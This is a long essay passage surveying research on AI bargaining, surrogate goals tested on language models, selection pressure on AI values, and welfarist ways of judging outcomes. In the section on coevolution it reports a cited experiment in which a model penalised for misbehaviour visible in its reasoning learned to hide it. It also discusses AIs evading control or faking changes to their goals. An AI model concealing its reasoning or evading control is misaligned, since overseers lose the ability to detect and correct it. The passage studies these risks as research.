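These improvements suit countries that can't assign probabilities to what their representatives will do. An agent that maximises expected utility does assign them. It may be fairly sure that its rival will give way, and worry that any plan to soften a clash would weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) works out when such an agent would still want such a plan.

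DiGiovanni and his co-authors model agents that act through programs that can read each other's code. Each agent takes the program it would have used anyway and adds a renegotiation step. If the original programs would reach an inefficient outcome, and both renegotiation steps pick the same improvement, the programs switch to it. Otherwise, they do what they would have done originally. DiGiovanni and his co-authors prove that, if nobody treats an agent worse for having a renegotiation step, every agent likes some program with one at least as much as its original program.

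The agents might still pick different improvements, so each program names a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and the two then choose from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent can expect at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In their example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses this, and failing to meet is worth nothing. If each assistant insists on its favourite, they don't meet. The lowest efficient payoff is 1, so with renegotiation each side gets at least 1.

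How much this guarantee is worth depends on what the agents value. For the paperclip and staple maximisers, the efficient outcomes include giving everything to the other agent, so the guarantee is zero units, which is less than either expects from war. The compassionate agent gains more from it. An executed threat would leave it at −10, but in its worst efficient outcome the paperclip maximiser takes all the matter and creates no suffering, which scores zero. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the compassionate agent can lose everything it has but can't score below zero. No higher guarantee is possible in general, because some beliefs would lead agents to settle for no more than this minimum. The theorem also requires programs that can read each other accurately, which few real opponents could do.

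### How often safe improvements exist

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested how widely the idea applies by looking for safe improvements in random two-player games. They generated 50,000 games of each size, from three to nine actions per player.

Besides changed instructions like those in the desert example, researchers have studied token games, in which each player writes down a symbolic move and both reveal their moves at the same time. The players have already committed to a real course of action for every pair of symbolic moves. The token game has the same structure as the original game, but its results are better. Players may also commit to destroying some of their own gains or paying each other, depending on the symbolic moves.

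| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| Changed instructions to representatives | 6.4% |
| A single agreed outcome | 7.5% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game, with destruction of gains | 10.6% |
| A token game, with payments | 46.3% |

Payments help most because the players can choose the outcome with the highest total payoff and then divide that total so that their incentives stay the same. In 33% of all games, though, a token game with payments could benefit only one player, leaving the other no better or worse off. In about 13% both could gain, but in most of those they would prefer different improvements. The games had random payoffs, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often real disputes would have a safe improvement.

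An outside investor can extend the method to almost every game that isn't a pure conflict. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the game of Chicken as an example, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both keep going, each gets −9. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. Their payoffs add up to 6 unless they crash, in which case they add up to −18.

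The drivers play with tokens instead of cars. If both tokens are "keep going", the drivers don't crash, but each must still end up with −9, so they pay the difference of 24 to an investor. An investor who expects this to happen once in 36 games would pay up to two thirds of a unit in advance for the right to that money. The drivers keep the advance payment whatever happens, and they have the same reasons to swerve as before. The investor could lose money, so the improvement is safe only for the drivers.

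### Giving language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat that costs the threatener the same amount. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

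The researchers compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples in which it answered surrogate threats as it would have answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step method asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and then respond to the rewritten version, each in a separate conversation.
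- A variant of the three-step method used a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

Separate conversations matter because a model might be less likely to give in if the conversation includes information that the threat is harmless. In the last step, the conversation contains only what appears to be an ordinary threat.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in. They compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it originally gave in to the ordinary threat, and averaged the squared differences. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same for every model they tested, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step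 method produced usable results in only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal could also distort a model's behaviour when nobody is threatening it. The researchers wrote 1,216 other scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning, such as in a bush fire. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5% when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. The researchers favour the three-step method because it closely matched fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects.

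The researchers had to correct two habits in the models before the experiment could work. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to serious ones. The researchers corrected both habits with prompts, so the results describe models whose responses to threats were carefully prepared. The models were also old by 2026, and newer ones might follow the simple prompt better.

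The experiment tested only the target of the threats. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, or which goal to threaten, so the results do not settle Baumann's main worries. The models could also only give in or refuse, whereas a restaurant owner facing rumours might run advertisements to counter them. It is hard to say what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. Oesterheld and his co-authors suggest that future experiments could measure how much other agents extort with each kind of threat.

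## Which goals gain ground under lasting competition

Both maximisers would rather not burn matter in a fight, but other losses from competition are harder to prevent. In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith distinguished competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race, from competition that favours some values over others. Both sides in an arms race would welcome an agreement to stop, but an agent that gains ground because of its values has no reason to accept one. Carlsmith is optimistic that agents will learn to avoid many arms races, but considers the advantage of some values over others the harder problem.

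This problem is about which values gain influence, regardless of who does the work. Carlsmith expects machines to outcompete humans at almost every kind of work. Human values could still keep their influence if the machines worked on people's behalf, just as a parent who hires a security guard still decides whom the guard protects. But even if engineers could give an AI a good goal as easily as a bad one, the content of the good goal might put the AI at a competitive disadvantage.

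### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a condition under which goals would not be a handicap. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an equivalent one to gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can use later for whatever they turn out to want.

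The name comes from the theory of board games. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy themselves.

The assumption looks most plausible when a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competes with a paperclip maximiser. If each begins with 50 units of matter and wants more, they have reason to build the same mines, develop the same weapons and sign the same treaties. They differ only at the end, when one turns its matter into paperclips and the other into happy minds. The utilitarian doesn't have to spy on its rival, because the best plan for gathering matter is the same for both. On average, each should keep half of whatever survives. If one had started with 30% of the matter, it should keep 30% of what survives. The assumption is only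 about shares, so it can hold even if the two agents destroy most of the matter.

People may find copying harder than an ideal utilitarian would, because they may care less about the distant future than a paperclip maximiser does. If humans and an AI have 50 units each, and humans spend 20 on present needs while the AI invests everything, humans are left with 30 of the remaining 80 units, or 37.5%. Christiano considered this a one-time loss that wouldn't change the competition afterwards. Dai objected that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value, if on reflection they would have wanted to save more.

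Dai also pointed out that people make mistakes. An AI that carries out its owner's mistaken plans will do worse than one that pursues its own goal with full skill, but an AI that overrules its owner is hard to control. Christiano replied that owners needn't choose the plans. They could tell the AI to gather influence for them to use later and to make sure they stay in charge of it. This would let people benefit from strategies they couldn't have devised, if the AI understands what staying in charge means. Dai thought Christiano was too vague about which of a person's wishes the AI should follow. Christiano shared a related worry that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

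### Values that are a handicap

Carlsmith's main counterexample to the assumption is an agent with locust-like values, which prizes fast growth and consumption of resources for their own sake. If burning a whole galaxy as fuel would let an agent reach the next one 1% faster, the utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser would have to give up a galaxy they could otherwise use, while a locust-like agent would give up nothing because it wanted to burn the galaxy anyway.

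A rival that wants weapons for their own sake causes a similar problem. In a contest between two ordinary maximisers with 50 units each, both spend 25 on weapons, but this rival spends all 50. The paperclip maximiser's best reply is then to spend about 21, which leaves it with only 9 units instead of 25. The rival would not sign a treaty to build fewer weapons, but both sides could still gain from a treaty that prevented a war if the war would destroy weapons the rival wanted to keep.

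Moral constraints can also put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a rival that does both. Even without strict rules, an agent may find that the most effective strategy harms something it cares about. The compassionate agent, for example, loses ten points for each unit of matter used to create suffering. If a new production method gave it 105 units instead of 100 but used one of them to create suffering, its score would fall from 100 to 94, whereas the paperclip maximiser would adopt the method. Carlsmith notes that people often reassure themselves with the success of liberal societies, but a hundred years of history covers few of the possible political systems, and more ruthless ones might be more competitive.

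Some values put an agent at a disadvantage because they require it to protect something fragile. An agent that cares about biological humans has to keep them alive, which gives its enemies an extra target. Reflection can also put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that stops to consider whether a profitable strategy is wrong may lose to one that doesn't, even if the second agent would have regretted the strategy on reflection. Some values may also be easier to persuade others to adopt.

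An agent that builds successors must also make sure they share its goal. Suppose the paperclip maximiser spends 5% of its resources on this in every generation, while a rival that doesn't care what its successors want spends nothing. If they start equal and otherwise grow at the same rate, the paperclip maximiser has 47% of the total after two generations but only 0.6% after a hundred. The rival's lack of concern about its successors' goals is sure to spread, but its original goal may not, because its successors may want something else.

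These examples refute the strategy-stealing assumption as a claim about all possible values, but Carlsmith admits that this is easy, because a critic can pick whichever rival is most dangerous. That rival may never arise, and agents with bad goals can also have scruples or fragile things to protect. There may not even be a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Carlsmith still expects some pressure towards locust-like values, because an agent that comes to want power for its own sake may gain a slight advantage long before power becomes its only goal.

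### A race to settle space

A slight advantage matters most in a long competition, and a race to settle the universe could last for billions of years. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models such a race. Colonists travel in "seeds", which land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up a colony and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that the first seed to arrive owns the oasis, because he doubts that anyone could enforce property rights against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The colonists start with varied values and make their own decisions.

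Let R be the resources a colony has available for launching seeds, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The colony can expect

R/(C × A)

surviving seeds. If this number were ten at the front of the wave, a lineage could launch earlier, with a tenth of the resources, and still expect one survivor. It would keep up its numbers and pull ahead of the rest. The same reasoning applies until no lineage can go faster without dying out. At the very front, each colony therefore launches many seeds, of which only one survives on average, and puts everything it can into speed. Colonists who want to use their resources for something else fall behind.

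Selection also favours tougher seeds. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light year, and only one in a trillion ordinary seeds would survive the journey, seeds with half the risk per light year would survive one time in a million. Halving the risk again would raise the odds to one in a thousand. A thousand of the toughest seeds would then produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

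Hanson expects colonists who fall behind in the race to leave large amounts of resources unused, because they are in a hurry to catch up and so have little interest in slow projects. His results depend on the race having lasted long enough for selection to determine how the colonists at the front behave.

Carl Shulman replied in 2012 that settlers who wanted to create happy lives would lose almost nothing to locusts. They could travel at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then use their resources for happy lives. A probe needs a huge store of data in any case, including maps and designs for building more probes. Shulman guessed that instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to this data. Since data would be a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the settlers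 would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the locusts travelled 10 billion light years. Chance differences, such as the distances between stars, would matter far more.

In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually decide the race. After travelling a trillion trillion light years, the locusts would be a trillion light years ahead. But our universe is expanding, so no one can reach galaxies more than a few billion light years away.

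Settlers who follow Shulman's strategy would still burn some resources for speed. If burning a galaxy won them 1% of the galaxies still unclaimed, they would do it as long as more than 100 remained and then stop, while the locusts would burn the last one too. Stopping in time takes foresight and self-control, although it may be easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a person. Shulman's argument gives good reason to think that such settlers could keep up with locusts, but it is weaker evidence about how much would be left, because both sides might burn a great deal before either had a reason to stop.

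The number of generations also affects which goals gain ground. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts Hanson's short journeys with long-range settlement, which involves few generations and uses limited resources. The online essay *Relativistic Colonization* describes Armstrong and Sandberg's proposal for one solar system to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, where each probe copies itself and spreads to the stars.

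If each journey covered 1,000 light years, crossing 10 billion light years would take ten million generations. Launching directly to a galaxy takes one, plus those needed to spread within it. Over so few generations, a 5% handicap in each doesn't build up much, and values have fewer chances to change by accident. Shulman also expected error-correcting codes to make accidental changes far rarer in machines than in animals. But *Space races* notes that Armstrong and Sandberg's kind of settlement isn't designed for speed, so competition among the settlers might push them towards a different strategy.

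### Whether defence is easier than attack

Settlers gain little by arriving first if they can't hold what they take. Hanson's model ignores differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis, and Shulman's patient settlers must keep their galaxies safe until they are ready to use them. Shulman thought the great distances between stars would help them do this. The threat of attack might rule out very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for a colder universe in which computers could do more with the same energy, but settlers could do their computing quickly instead.

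Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence has the advantage in space. If it doesn't, locust-like neighbours could invade lightly defended galaxies, and everyone else would have to build large arsenals. A commenter on the talk put the chance that defence mostly has the advantage at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The 20% follows from the 80% if locusts would destroy nearly all of that value when attack has the advantage and almost none when defence does. But locusts could keep whatever they reached first even when defence has the advantage, so the loss might be larger.

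The commenter thought two other dangers were about as serious. One was a race to launch probes, which would favour people who don't stop to reflect. The other was vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and destroys everything in its path. If a small group could start it, ordinary defences would be useless, and somebody would have to police every inhabited region. The argument about locusts depends heavily on these estimates, which are all guesses because nobody has evidence from an actual war in space.

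### Selection among trading AI agents

Selection can act on agents' goals if the agents multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, even if they never settle galaxies. Mohseni's misaligned AI variants multiply this way when monitors don't penalise them. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) examines whether AI agents could penalise one another by refusing to trade once humans have lost all control.

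In Chassang's model, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and each needs a partner from the other group to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Agents that invest more take over more of the farms that fall vacant. An agent that sends half its beer to humans therefore spreads half as fast as a selfish agent that makes the same trades.

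Agents that share unconditionally soon die out. They can protect themselves by refusing to trade with selfish agents, but then agents that share and trade with anybody can spread by chance, because nobody punishes them for failing to refuse. Once enough agents have stopped refusing, the selfish ones return. Adding a rule against trading with those who fail to refuse leaves the same problem, however many such rules are added, because nobody punishes agents for dropping the last one. The rule therefore has to apply to itself, so that agents trade only with those that share and also follow this same rule.

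A population that follows such a rule drives out a small group of selfish agents but not a large one. Suppose that rule-followers send half their beer to humans and refuse to trade with selfish agents, who make up a fraction u of the population. Selfish agents find a willing partner with probability u and invest all their beer, so they grow in proportion to u, while rule-followers grow in proportion to (1 − u)/2. The two rates are equal when u is one third. Above that, the rule-followers die out, even if they start as a majority.

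Chance changes will occasionally push a small population past this point, and it is harder to push it back. If s is the share of beer that goes to humans and N is the number of agents, Chassang proves that when such changes are rare and equally likely in both directions, the rule-followers' average share of the population approaches

(1 − s)^(N − 1)/(1 + (1 − s)^(N − 1)).

With s at one half, this is about 0.1% for only 11 agents, and it is practically zero for 100.

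A more pragmatic agent shares and refuses trades only while its own kind is a large majority, and otherwise acts selfishly. It is never at a disadvantage against selfish agents. Chassang proves that, with suitable thresholds and rare changes, a population of pragmatic and selfish agents is entirely pragmatic at least half the time.

Chassang then tested these rules with a language model, GPT-6 Luna, which made every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a short list of written principles. After each round, the model revised the lists based on what had happened, and 40 farms changed hands. The table shows averages over ten runs for each set of starting principles.

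| Starting principles | Beer sent to humans | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 2,371 | 13.9% | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 3,412 | 21.6% | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective in the same way | 3,472 | 26.7% | 76% |
| Pragmatic version of the third set | 4,334 | 33.0% | 77% |

The strictest agents sent humans a larger share of the beer than the milder enforcers did, but hardly any more beer in total, because they refused so many trades. Every population started with a rule to return half, but the share fell over time in all of them. In the last 20 rounds, it averaged about 6% for the first three groups. The pragmatic agents stayed ahead throughout but did not stop the decline.

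Chassang chose rapid turnover and frequent changes to save money, so we can infer little about real systems from the speed of the decline. The agents could also read each other's principles, which real competitors might hide, and they needed one another to produce anything. If a few large firms made everything themselves, refusing to trade with them would achieve nothing. The principles were also instructions in a prompt, which the model could lose or weaken more easily than an agent would give up a terminal value.

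### When selection favours helping humans

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study a world in which humans can still help the AIs that help them. The AI systems in each lineage share the same model and infrastructure, so one failure can hit every copy at once. In each generation, a copy either serves humans, giving up a fraction c of its resources for reproduction, or serves only itself. A shared failure occurs with probability p, and only restored copies can carry on afterwards. Humans restore a copy with probability s if it served them and 1 − s if it didn't.

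If AIs can't restore themselves after a failure, and humans always restore only the copies that served them, a lineage that never serves humans grows fastest until the first failure, when it disappears. A lineage whose copies all serve humans survives but grows more slowly in every generation. The lineage with the highest long-run growth has a fraction p/c of its copies serve humans, where p is the chance of a failure in each generation and c is the fraction of growth a copy gives up by serving. Serving humans works like insurance, so selection favours more of it when failures are common or when serving slows growth only a little, even if the AIs don't understand or intend this.

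If h is the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of humans' ability to restore them, the favoured fraction becomes

p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The table assumes that failures occur in 2% of generations and that serving humans costs 10% of a copy's resources.

| Humans restore the right copies | AIs' ability to restore themselves | Copies that serve humans |
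|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | none | 20% |
| 95% | none | 15% |
| 85% | none | 0% |
| 100% | a tenth of humans' | 10% |
| 100% | a quarter of humans' | 0% |

Humans can do better by also rewarding helpful copies when nothing has failed. If the extra reward makes up for what a copy loses by serving humans, selection favours a lineage in which every copy serves them.

The arrangement could weaken if AIs invest in restoring themselves, or become so numerous that humans can restore only a small fraction of them. It could also weaken if people stop checking which AIs were helpful, since checking takes effort and people benefit from it even if they leave it to others.

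The fraction of helpful copies that selection favours may also be too small to sustain humanity. If each self-serving copy harms humans as much as each helpful copy benefits them, AI does net harm unless at least half the copies are helpful, and the table's best case is only 20%. The human population could then shrink as AIs became more numerous. If the AIs cannot restore themselves, however, their numbers fall as humans become less able to restore them, which in the model stops them from driving humans to extinction.

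Punishment has limits too. Lo and Zhao find that weak penalties don't deter self-serving behaviour, while very strong ones favour AIs that only appear helpful or that evade control. They cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which developers penalised a model for misbehaviour visible in its written reasoning, and the model learned to hide it. Even if control establishes helpful behaviour, that behaviour fades once the control ends, unless humans keep rewarding it.

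The insurance result requires copies of a lineage to act independently of one another. If they all made the same choice in each generation, a lineage could not protect itself by mixing strategies, and selection would almost always favour one pure strategy. Copies of a single model might well behave alike.

### Whether competition produces familiar values

In these models, caring about humans puts an agent at a disadvantage that only some outside benefit can offset. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more hopefully in a December 2025 talk that competition also creates values. Human kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved among creatures that competed hard for survival. A group whose members help one another can defeat a collection of individuals who don't, and it lasts longer if its members punish those who take advantage. Millidge thinks that many competing AIs might develop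 similar values for similar reasons.

Millidge also doubts that competition would make every agent the same. Many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean. An organism has a limited amount of energy, so becoming better at one thing usually makes it worse at another. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in exploiting its weaknesses, which reduces its advantage.

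Cooperative values evolve only when agents have roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good memories and something to gain from one another, however. One agent may be stronger than any other as long as it isn't stronger than all the others united against it. Limited intelligence also matters. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. An AI that could identify those cases might cooperate while it was useful, without valuing cooperation for its own sake.

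Millidge says these forces would be weak between, for example, an AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers, because such single-minded agents have little to trade.

Commenters on the talk argued that useful cooperation differs from friendship. A friend values the other person, whereas an agent that cooperates only because it benefits will stop when it no longer does. Habit does little to prevent this, because even people readily drop habits that stop working, such as using a particular kind of calendar. Another commenter pointed out that the AIs' affection and trust might not extend to humans. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but few people would value a world that contained only companies.

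Millidge largely accepted this, replying that competition can produce good values, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't always. Even if competition often leads to cooperation, that cooperation might not include humans or resemble what people mean by goodness. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect AIs to cooperate with their peers than to expect them to care about anyone weaker.

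### Rewriting a goal in order to compete

Selection changes which agents survive, but an agent might also change its own goal to improve its chances. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions under which a maximiser would probably want to do this. The maximiser must expect the change to bring about more of what it wants now, care how other agents treat it, and have a goal that those agents can at least partly see. A paperclip maximiser might start to value keeping its promises, because partners who could see the change would trust it and help it make more paperclips. An agent with no serious rivals would have no reason to change its goal.

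Readable goals are a further problem for the strategy-stealing assumption. A utilitarian can copy everything a paperclip maximiser does, but others who can read the utilitarian's goal may still treat it differently. To copy its rival completely, the utilitarian might have to change its goal too, giving up part of what it was competing for.

An agent can make a series of changes to its goal that each look sensible but together lead to disaster by its original goal. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt a goal that weights the two products equally. A powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 20 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce 90 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the allies' shared goal,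 war is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and giving in is worth 0.5 × 90 = 45, so both give in. The former paperclip maximiser has now voluntarily changed its goal twice and wants a world without paperclips.

It could have guarded against this by accepting the alliance only if any later change also had to look good by its original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser might then have trusted it less, because its old goal would still have had some control. Partners may also suspect that an agent has hidden a program that will later restore its old goal. The agent might search for such a program too, since it would no longer want its old goal back.

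The pressure on agents' goals is strongest in what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment. Many agents with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, and the agents fail to agree on any limits. An agent that puts 51% of its concern into loyalty to its allies is then a more attractive ally than one that puts in 50%, so the second must match it or die. The same applies at every higher percentage, until the survivors care about almost nothing except what helps them survive. Agents that began with paperclips, staples or happiness as their goals could end up with nearly the same goal, though different environments might favour different versions of it.

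The argument is purely theoretical and relies on agents being able to check that another agent's change of goal is real. If they can't, each agent does better by faking the change. The same ability could also help agents escape the trap, because they could agree that nobody may give up more than half of their original goal and then watch for cheats. Miller and colleagues warn that an agent might still break the agreement in a way that only one neighbour could see, to win that neighbour's support.

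### Limiting the competition

If some values have a lasting advantage, Carlsmith thinks the main remedy is to prevent or limit the competition itself. Governments could forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values, or restrict space settlement, rapid reproduction and weapons build-up. The paperclip maximiser, the staple maximiser and the utilitarian would all lose if locusts spread, so they have reason to form a coalition to enforce such limits, which would be easier while dangerous agents were still rare. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise argues that the temperaments and goals of future settlers depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but larger groups compete with little restraint.

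Limits that worked across many star systems would require great foresight and power. Carlsmith worries that the authority enforcing them could become tyrannical or stop people from learning and experimenting. Competition might also continue inside that authority and favour officials who wanted power for its own sake. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned.

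A civilisation that held back its own growth might also lose to aliens that had not. Carlsmith accepts that such a civilisation could do little against locust-like aliens that had already grown to full strength, but guesses that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach.

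## Judging the outcomes by welfare

Whether a deal between the two maximisers is efficient depends only on what those two want, not on anyone else's interests or on whether paperclips are worth having. Welfarism is a standard that covers everyone. Bramble, in *Welfarism*, defines it as the view that how good one possible world is compared with another depends entirely on how well individuals fare in each.

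Welfarism explains why many people feel that nothing would matter in a universe without sentient beings. And most things that clearly seem good, such as health and prosperity, seem good mainly because they improve lives.

Pure welfarism counts only how well off individuals are. A pure welfarist would therefore never spend scarce matter on something that benefits nobody if that matter could make somebody better off. Impure welfarism also counts other facts about individuals' well-being, such as how equally they share it or whether they take pleasure in something cruel, so it can favour an outcome that is best for no one. If the paperclip maximiser enjoyed its rival's defeat and was better off for it, a pure welfarist would have to count the enjoyment as an improvement, but an impure welfarist could treat it as worthless.

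Welfarists also disagree about what welfare consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the three standard kinds of theory. Hedonists think welfare consists in good experience, and desire theorists think it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whatever they feel or want. Their lists don't include paperclips but often include achievement. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) cites an account on which the best achievements meet hard goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. An agent that turned a galaxy into paperclips might do very well by that measure.

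### If satisfied preferences count

Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a universe that contains only Chris, who only cares about building domino towers. Tomasik's intuition is that it would be good for Chris to build them, because nobody there has any other view of what matters. Tomasik then adds Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers. If she cares twice as much as Chris, it becomes better not to build any. By the same reasoning, a universe containing only a paperclip maximiser ought to be full of paperclips.

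It is difficult to say that one agent cares twice as much as another, since their choices provide no common scale. The table scores four outcomes of the running example in three ways, assuming that the maximisers can have welfare. In the merger, the successor makes 60 paperclips and 40 staples. The war destroys 40 units and leaves 30 of each product.

| Outcome | Paperclips and staples count equally | A staple counts three times as much | Only the worse-off agent counts |
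|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip victory | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Even split | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Merger | 100 | 180 | 40 |
| Destructive war | 60 | 120 | 30 |

War does worse than the split or the merger in every column because it leaves both agents with less, and to that extent waste is a loss for anyone who counts satisfied preferences. But in two of the three columns, war does better than a paperclip victory that wasted nothing. If a staple counts for more than about 2.3 paperclips, 30 of each are worth more than 100 paperclips. The ranking of the three outcomes without waste depends entirely on how the welfarist compares the two agents.

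None of the usual scales is satisfactory. Shulman and Bostrom warn that weighting each agent by its bargaining power comes close to "might makes right", and this weighting does not help anyone who wants to protect the weak. Tomasik objects to scoring every agent's worst possible outcome as 0 and its best as 100, using the example of an agent that can only ever eat either 62 or 63 cookies. On this scale, the last cookie would matter as much to that agent as the difference between a fulfilling life and days of torture would to somebody else.

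In the table, a paperclip also counts as a benefit to the paperclip maximiser even if it never learns that the paperclip exists. Some desire theorists count only desires about a person's own life, so they would give the maximiser no credit for paperclips in a distant galaxy. Tomasik leans the other way, giving the example that reading a friend's private diary goes against her wishes even if she never finds out. This disagreement matters most for the merger, because both maximisers shut down before their successor has made anything. If wishes still count after death, the merger is worth 60 paperclips to one and 40 staples to the other. If they don't, only the successor's satisfaction counts, and the successor gets exactly the mixture it wants.

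A welfarist of this kind also has to decide whether to value satisfied preferences in general or only those of existing agents. If all satisfied preferences count, it would be good to create minds whose wishes are easy to grant, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Filling the 100 units of matter with such minds could then be better than making any paperclips or staples. If only the preferences of existing agents count, there would be no reason to create such minds, since neither maximiser wants them.

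### If only experience counts

To a hedonist, paperclips and staples are worthless in themselves, so she can't rank the four outcomes without knowing which minds exist and how they feel. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* points out that a civilisation of paperclip makers could be conscious and enjoy its work. Wanting a paperclip is no stranger than wanting a luxury watch, and people get satisfaction from watches. If the paperclip maximiser enjoys its success and the staple maximiser feels nothing, a paperclip victory is the best of the four outcomes. If neither feels anything, and nobody else is affected, all four are equally worthless.

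The merger replaces two minds with one. If both agents were happy and their successor is only as happy as each of them was, the merger halves the total happiness, even though both agents chose it. The successor might make up for this by running many happy minds, but the merger agreement doesn't require it to.

On this view, a war is bad because of the suffering of fighters and bystanders and the good lives it cuts short. If unconscious machines fought it in an empty region of space, a hedonist could regret only the happy lives that the matter lost in the war might have supported. Welfarists also disagree about whether those missing lives count. Narrow welfarists compare two worlds only by how well off the individuals who exist in both are, so they think nobody is worse off for never having existed. Wide welfarists think a world can be better because its inhabitants are better off, whoever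 they are.

The narrow view runs into trouble when one population replaces another, as might happen often among minds that are easy to create and delete. Bramble describes three worlds with two people in each:

- In the first world, Adam has a welfare of 2 and Bill has 1.
- In the second, Bill has 2 and Cassie has 1.
- In the third, Cassie has 2 and Adam has 1.

Bill is better off in the second world than in the first, Cassie is better off in the third than in the second, and Adam is better off in the first than in the third. A narrow welfarist therefore seems to rank the worlds in a circle, while a wide welfarist can call them equally good.

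### Efficient deals and everyone else

Suppose humans live on ten of the 100 units of matter and neither maximiser cares about them. Any efficient deal between the maximisers uses all 100 units, so the humans die even if the maximisers never fight. A war might leave the maximisers too weak to take the humans' ten units, though it might also kill the humans sooner.

Clifton separates conflict that is harmful to the AIs involved from conflict that is harmful by human standards. A conflict can be bad by either measure without being bad by the other. If two AIs settled a dispute with a battle that used up two units of their own matter and wrecked the ten units that humans live on, they might regard the loss as minor. Making AIs better at bargaining would help humans only if humans took part in the bargaining or at least one of the AIs cared about them.

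To somebody who wants neither paperclips nor staples, a unit of matter lost in battle is no worse than one made into a paperclip, and it can be better. The compassionate agent loses ten points for each unit that anyone uses to create suffering. Suppose two maximisers run their factories on suffering minds, which take up a tenth of the matter in use. If the maximisers make peace and use all 100 units, ten units go into suffering, and the compassionate agent scores −100. If they first destroy 40 units in a war and use the remaining 60, six units go into suffering, and it scores −60. It should prefer the war unless the fighting would turn more than four units into suffering. If the factories ran on happy minds instead, it would prefer peace.

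### Whether a maximiser would fill space with minds

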